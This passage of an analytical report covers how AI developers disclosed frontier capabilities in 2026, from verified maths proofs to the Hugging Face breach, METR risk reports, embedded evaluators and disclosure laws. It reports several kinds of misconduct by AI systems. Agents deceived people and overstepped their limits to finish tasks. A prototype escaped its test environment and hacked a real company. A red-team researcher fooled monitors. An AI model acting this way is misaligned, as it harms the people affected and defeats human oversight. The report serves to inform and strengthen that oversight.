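1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
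2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

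The volunteers did this in about a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected the proof.

This is much stronger outside verification than any benchmark score or safety test can offer. Outsiders could start checking on the day of the announcement, without access to the model or Anthropic's permission. By comparison, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the o3 preview's test once the company had replaced the model.

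However, the check covers only the formal statement, and a developer may also publish an ordinary written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof and the written proof did not match for OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move (study summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof. In November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the most demanding of these tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

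### What the proof leaves out

A correct proof is evidence that a model succeeded at least once. To know how often it succeeds, readers also need to know how many problems it failed to solve. OpenAI provided a rough figure in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tackled about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. This suggests a success rate of roughly 9% if each family counts once, or 18% if each manuscript does. Williams counts 706 results and Quanta Magazine counts 377, so neither percentage is precise. Even a model that solves one open problem in ten is far more useful to a mathematician than one that succeeded once by luck, and a single proof would not have shown which kind this model was.

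Anthropic was unusually open about a failure in August. It had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude could not, but it found a different new result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic published that result, had two of its mathematicians examine it, and said that the original problem remained unsolved. The post made the November proof more informative because readers could see that Anthropic had gone from failure to success in about three months, although the two attempts may have involved very different amounts of human work.

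Readers also can't tell from a finished proof how much it cost to produce, which largely determines how many other people could do the same thing. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten of its August results took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices of its existing Sol model, or $200 a result. That figure leaves out the time people spent preparing the manuscripts, and it is unclear whether it includes problems the model tried and failed to solve. The October results averaged about three hours of computing each, measured against the "Pro" mode of ChatGPT. Both figures come from OpenAI, and checking the proofs can't confirm them.

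The amount of human help is perhaps the hardest thing to judge. When OpenAI entered First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians posed to AI systems in early 2026, it disclosed that people had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems and that it had passed answers back and forth between its internal model and ChatGPT for checking and style. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Without these disclosures, readers could easily have credited one model with work that involved two models and human selection.

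Accounts of the Riemann proof differ on how much Alpöge contributed. Quanta, as Torres summarises it, contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert guidance. Alpöge's own note gives a timeline of just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to carry over to the whole numbers a method that had already worked for a simpler version of the problem. According to Maier, he also admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. It therefore seems unlikely that Alpöge could have found the proof alone, but nobody can say whether Claude could have found it with a less expert partner, which matters more for judging the danger from other users.

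The announcement came four days after the end of Alpöge's timeline and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leaders, and he rejected the cynical explanation. Four days is a very short lag for a result of this size, but people who bought shares on the first day did not know about it.

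### Is the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign?

Many people had expected AI to take longer to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. So even people who had followed the subject closely learned something new about the pace of AI from the proof.

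The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes the possibility of danger seriously but points out that the kind of intelligence needed for the result may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

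Williams's doubt is a good reason not to treat the proof as a measure of general ability. It is less reassuring about danger, because mathematics and programming are the skills needed for hacking, codebreaking and some kinds of AI research. A developer could settle much of the argument by publishing the model's results in those areas alongside the proof. Alpöge offered only an impression, saying that the progress he had seen was "one dawn across science of something far greater" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). His claim may prove right, but it is too vague to test.

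### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI published much broader evidence in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post contained a record of pretraining loss for OpenAI's base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

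A language model reads text as a series of tokens, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss for a whole text is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69, using natural logarithms; at one quarter, it would be 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which makes the same information more intuitive. A probability of one half gives a perplexity of 2, and one quarter gives 4, as though the model were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

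Researchers like to measure loss because almost anything a model learns can help it predict text. For instance, knowledge of what a program is for helps in predicting its next line. Loss also changes smoothly, whereas a model may fail every problem on a difficult test until it suddenly begins to solve some.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. Private code is a sensible choice because it is less likely than public internet text to have been in the model's training data. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and the figures measure progress at predicting only one company's code.

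METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate loss to the computing power used in training. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

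where C is computing power, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are constants. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of what remains above E, so each doubling brings a smaller absolute improvement than the last. If a developer's computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, its loss should fall more and more slowly. A sevenfold acceleration therefore suggests that something else changed, such as better training methods or data, or a sharp rise in the computing power that went into each model.

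OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, as it already had in mathematics. If that happens, AI would be speeding up the development of its own successors. The loss figures are consistent with this having already begun, but they can't show what caused the acceleration, because loss falls the same way whether people or machines come up with the ideas.

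METR's calculation is also only as reliable as OpenAI's data. An outside analyst can confirm that the published numbers imply a sevenfold acceleration, but not that OpenAI measured them correctly. For example, the result depends heavily on whether every model was tested on the same code. AI-written code is probably easier for another AI to predict, so if the test set included more of it over time, progress would look faster than it was.

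A loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that useful or dangerous abilities are growing seven times faster. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting a given loss into, for example, a model's chance of breaking into a company network. Governments can learn from published loss figures that they may have less time than they thought, but they need tests of particular abilities to know what to prepare for.

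No product launch required OpenAI to publish its loss curve, which is commercially valuable because it shows competitors how quickly the company is improving. The post also gave the public firmer evidence than employees' accounts of much stronger internal models. But METR dates the start of the acceleration to early 2026, and OpenAI would have seen each model's loss as it trained. The company may have needed several models to be sure of the trend, but it probably saw the first signs many months before the public did.

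### Publishing one cryptographic attack and restricting others

A developer can normally publish a mathematical theorem and its full proof without putting anyone at risk. In cryptography, however, a proof that an encryption method is weak may also show how to break it.

Anthropic published one such result on 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength, which reduces the work of breaking it by far more than half. For example, halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴,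 about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Anthropic's disclosure of the attack on HAWK was one of the more complete for a research result. The company named the model and reported that one researcher had worked with it, and that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The model's system card, published in April, covered its other known risks. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the next day, which is good evidence that the attack was real. Publication was also fairly safe because nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

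By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said they had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

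The companies had a much better reason to withhold these details than to withhold a benchmark score. Replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take years, far longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw, because so many devices and programs depend on it. Attackers can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so even a prompt replacement would not protect messages already copied.

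The public still learned from the statement that AI had found weaknesses serious enough to restrict, that the government knew about them, and that the companies were deliberately leaving something out. But a bank or hospital could not tell from it whether it used an affected system. The public also had to take the companies' word that there was no immediate threat. The government could check that judgement, but the National Security Agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

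The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which supports that concern. If a rival can find the same weakness a few weeks later, secrecy protects people only until the rival finds it or the vulnerable system is replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their account easier to check later by publishing hashes of the restricted findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws, and by setting a date to review whether each one still needs to be secret.

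## What did developers leave unannounced, and how did it come out?

A list of announcements, however complete, cannot show how often developers stayed silent. A company that has announced ten significant findings may have made only those ten, or it may have made a hundred. The ten are also unlikely to be typical, because the company chose which findings to announce.

Other sources reveal some of what companies kept quiet, but each is biased. Anyone can notice a missing system card, but only for a model the public knows about. Journalists hear from employees who want to talk. Incidents expose abilities that cause trouble for somebody outside the company, and evaluators can examine only the companies that give them access. These sources can prove that a developer stayed silent in a particular case, but they can't reliably show how often developers do so.

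### Missing and late system cards

Three well-known models reached the public in 2025 without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. This was a weak reason to wait, because people were already using the model and an experimental label does nothing to reduce misuse.

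OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This reason had some merit. Two days later OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a full system card, so GPT-4.1 probably added little danger. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as "frontier", and customers had to trust its judgment that the model needed no report.

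xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results on release day and did not publish them, which is harder to excuse than not having run the tests in time.

Comparisons across companies suggest that these lapses were not isolated. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also changed the questions. Both Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored below the average. The index covers much more than risk, including training data and computing power, so a low score does not show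 that a company hid a dangerous ability.

Outsiders know particularly little about what Chinese developers find before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's own evaluations, including three reports from 2025 on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. METR marks these three "no company involvement" and its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. It could test models the Chinese companies had already published, but not what they were using internally.

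### What the press found out

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a company that cancels a release also loses the usual occasion to publish its test results. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, whose cancellation the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the Journal wrote that the model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and that it could do more complex tasks with less human help.

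OpenAI confirmed later that day that it had shelved the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Shelving the model was responsible, and OpenAI explained the decision frankly once asked, but the public learned of the problem from a newspaper. OpenAI may have planned to explain the cancellation itself in October, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have.

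Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model, but in this case too the public first heard the news from the press.

The broadest press account, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), appeared in Axios on 24 November. It cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. They said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

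An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of one recent model to allow for more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that the internal models were much stronger.

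Anonymous employees may exaggerate, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. The article also contains no test scores, so outsiders can't work out what "far more powerful" means in practice. Still, the claim fits well with the mathematical results of the same autumn, which some model must have produced. Mills also reported a detail missing from one of those announcements, that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

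### The Hugging Face breach

An incident can force a developer to disclose what its models did, because the victim may report it first. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose model was involved. Five days later, in a post that Willison called a confession, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

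The full story took about six weeks to come out.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | In a separate incident, OpenAI had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment |
| 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" from OpenAI had carried out the breach during a test |
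| 28 July | OpenAI had never intended to release the second model, which was an internal research prototype |
| 26 August | The prototype had been the main driver of the breach, and OpenAI had missed warning signs in May and June |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was sharing early findings partly to help people judge "what models are now capable of". The company quickly published a real capability finding. It also disclosed the stronger prototype, though it could have mentioned only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already known. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI for its help with the investigation.

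OpenAI's disclosure was nevertheless a response to Hugging Face's. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI might have come forward anyway. Its 20 July post about the other incident is some evidence that it would have, since no victim had gone public before that post.

The correction of 28 July mattered because "pre-release" suggests a product that the public will soon be able to examine. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype, so it would probably never have had a system card, and without the breach outsiders might not have heard of it.

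OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and an internal team had seen related behaviour about a month earlier. Staff decided in June that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some of these early signals could have led to a quicker response. An earlier public statement probably would not have prevented the breach, but it would have given companies that host AI services some reason to expect a breach.

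In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. If they found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look, they hadn't been hiding anything, but they had monitored their models poorly. If they already knew, they had kept quiet until a rival made the subject unavoidable. Either way, an incident at one company led two others to disclose their own, which suggests that the public record before July was badly incomplete.

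### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators with access to internal models can learn what developers have not announced without waiting for a leak or an accident. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that testing a model alone cannot reveal the many risks that depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model.

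The largest attempt so far to look inside several companies is METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. It organised the evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation.

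- For means, METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies what their agents did in daily work.
- For motive, it studied incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some came from system cards, some from METR's own tests, and some from private reports by the companies.
- For opportunity, it examined how the companies monitored their agents. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model.

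According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

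METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

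The researcher inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model has to do most of its difficult thinking in writing that monitors can read.

The public learned more about internal models from these findings than from anything any of the four companies had volunteered by then, except possibly Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. The findings also covered February and March 2026 rather than a particular product. A report on a period can include prototypes and cancelled models that a report tied to a release will miss.

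The companies still controlled much of what became public. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve which of its non-public evidence went into the public version, according to METR's thread, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's headline conclusions also cover the four companies together, so readers can't use them to judge any one company's announcements. All four had agreed to take part, and a developer with something worse to hide could have declined.

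### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which covered the period up to 15 July, is the best evidence that a company will sometimes volunteer bad news. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it had no plans to ship, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much alarming information the company had shared that it "did not have to disclose", on the assumption that it had not left out the worst.

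The report also revealed a gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the protections began, until April 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller group than the general public and Anthropic knows more about them. The 2025 announcement gave no hint of the gap, and outsiders could not have found it by testing the public product. They learned about it fifteen months after it opened and four months after it closed.

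METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes an important difference between them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

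METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because the public sentence, though consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, would have led readers to believe that the company was comfortably below a threshold it thought it might have crossed.

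The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed it already.

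### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied the acceleration itself in much greater depth between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the scores of internal models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

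METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR fitted one growth rate to Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

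When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though this estimate was much less certain than the acceleration itself.

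This finding depended on the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. An outsider could therefore have studied every system card and still misjudged how fast the company was moving.

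However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because details of how a company trains its models would help competitors, and faster competitors would make the problem worse. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement of it, and METR itself says the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

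METR did win the right to reveal when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers could tell when something had been left out. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under much weaker terms. METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but readers would have had less protection if the company had disliked the findings.

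### Embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies for longer. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic could not veto their reports, but could require narrow redactions.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations. Their tasks differ a good deal.

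| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a preliminary plan to test its monitors |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
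| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

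The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The Transluce pilot is shorter, at six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

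Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

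The critics are right that this falls well short of what Altman promised. An employee with worrying news is the person least likely to want the company involved before speaking. But OpenAI has reasons for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every outside team with deep access gives attackers another target.

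Embedded assessors will also help less with the selection problem than their title suggests. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so an assessor could publish an excellent report without telling the public what the strongest internal model can do. To find out how often a company stays silent, an assessor would need to see a full list of its significant capability findings and be free to publish at least how many it had not announced, and none of the four tasks includes that.

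### How long is the announcement lag?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that the public typically hears of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He gave this figure in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, without listing cases. He expected the delay to grow because leaders of an advanced project would fear public backlash, faster competition and government intervention.

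Enough dates have since come out to make a rough comparison.

| Finding | Earliest known date inside a company | Public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of Anthropic's 3-SAT method | 16 October 2026 | By the end of October | At most 15 days |
| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, when staff began using it | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Internal agents' ability to start a small rogue deployment | February to March 2026, when METR tested them | 19 May 2026 | 7 to 15 weeks |
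| OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face breach | Late May 2026 | In full on 26 August 2026 | About 3 months |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | Early 2026 | 22 November 2026 | 8 to 11 months |

Most of these lags are at or below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. The exception is the pretraining loss, whose date is also the hardest to establish.

The dates in the table are mostly later than those Kokotajlo had in mind. The first signs of Mythos Preview's ability appeared during training, and METR's tests show only that the agents had their abilities by the time of testing. If these abilities actually appeared a month or two earlier than the table says, Mythos Preview and the internal agents would fall within or near his range. The 3-SAT method would not, because Anthropic gave the day it was discovered. Developers have a strong reason to publish mathematics quickly, because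 a rival may get there first. OpenAI nearly did, publishing its own refutation in the same month.

The five cases also suffer from the selection problem. A company that waited a year to announce something has more reason to leave out the date of discovery than one that announced it promptly. More importantly, a lag can be measured only once it has ended. The models that Axios' sources described in November may have abilities that their developers noticed in the summer and have still not announced. Any average of the known cases is therefore probably too low. Three to nine months remains a reasonable guess for dangerous capabilities, though the lag for some of them is quite possibly longer.

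## What would existing laws have required in these cases?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to tell the public about a capability when the developer discovers it. They require a public report when the developer releases a model, confidential reports to a government, or both. In the five main cases, the developers mostly published more than these laws would have required. The laws would have made the biggest difference for models released without a system card.

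### Which models do the laws cover?

All four sets of rules identify powerful models mainly by the computing used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Rules | In force | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations, if developed, deployed or operating in the state |
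| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, toward its compute threshold. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The final RAISE Act copies these definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with such a law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

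Whether these laws would have applied to the older models depends on how much computation was used to train them. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures for o3 and Claude Opus 4. If those models fell below the threshold, SB 53 would have required nothing for either. Both were very probably above the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

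### Duties triggered by release

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. The same applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. Every covered developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework, and their results
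- how far outside evaluators were involved
- whatever else it did to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information is enough.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. If a criminal used a model to write an attack, then launched and directed it himself, the case would not obviously meet any of these three conditions.

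Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them. They can change a framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details from their reports, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, which helps readers notice omissions.

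The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical release duties, but it requires a framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail". New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the law could become stricter without a new vote.

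The European rules require companies to give more information to regulators and less to the public. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must also send a detailed Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office when a model goes on the EU market. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that they must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before the model goes on the market. They have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

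### Duties that reach internal use

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the only one of the four whose requirements did not depend on a model's release. Under Section 4.2, companies developing or intending to develop the most powerful models had to report to the federal government on their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. The public would not have seen these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

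SB 53 comes closest to replacing the order. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

California's legislature considered making this information public and decided against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final version, lists the changes legislators made in response to opposition. They removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure rules, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

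RAISE also requires confidential quarterly summaries, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the New York office to agree to it.

In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training. The Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But a company must provide that report only for a model it places on the EU market, so the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI never meant to sell, would not have needed one. Charnock and colleagues also point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

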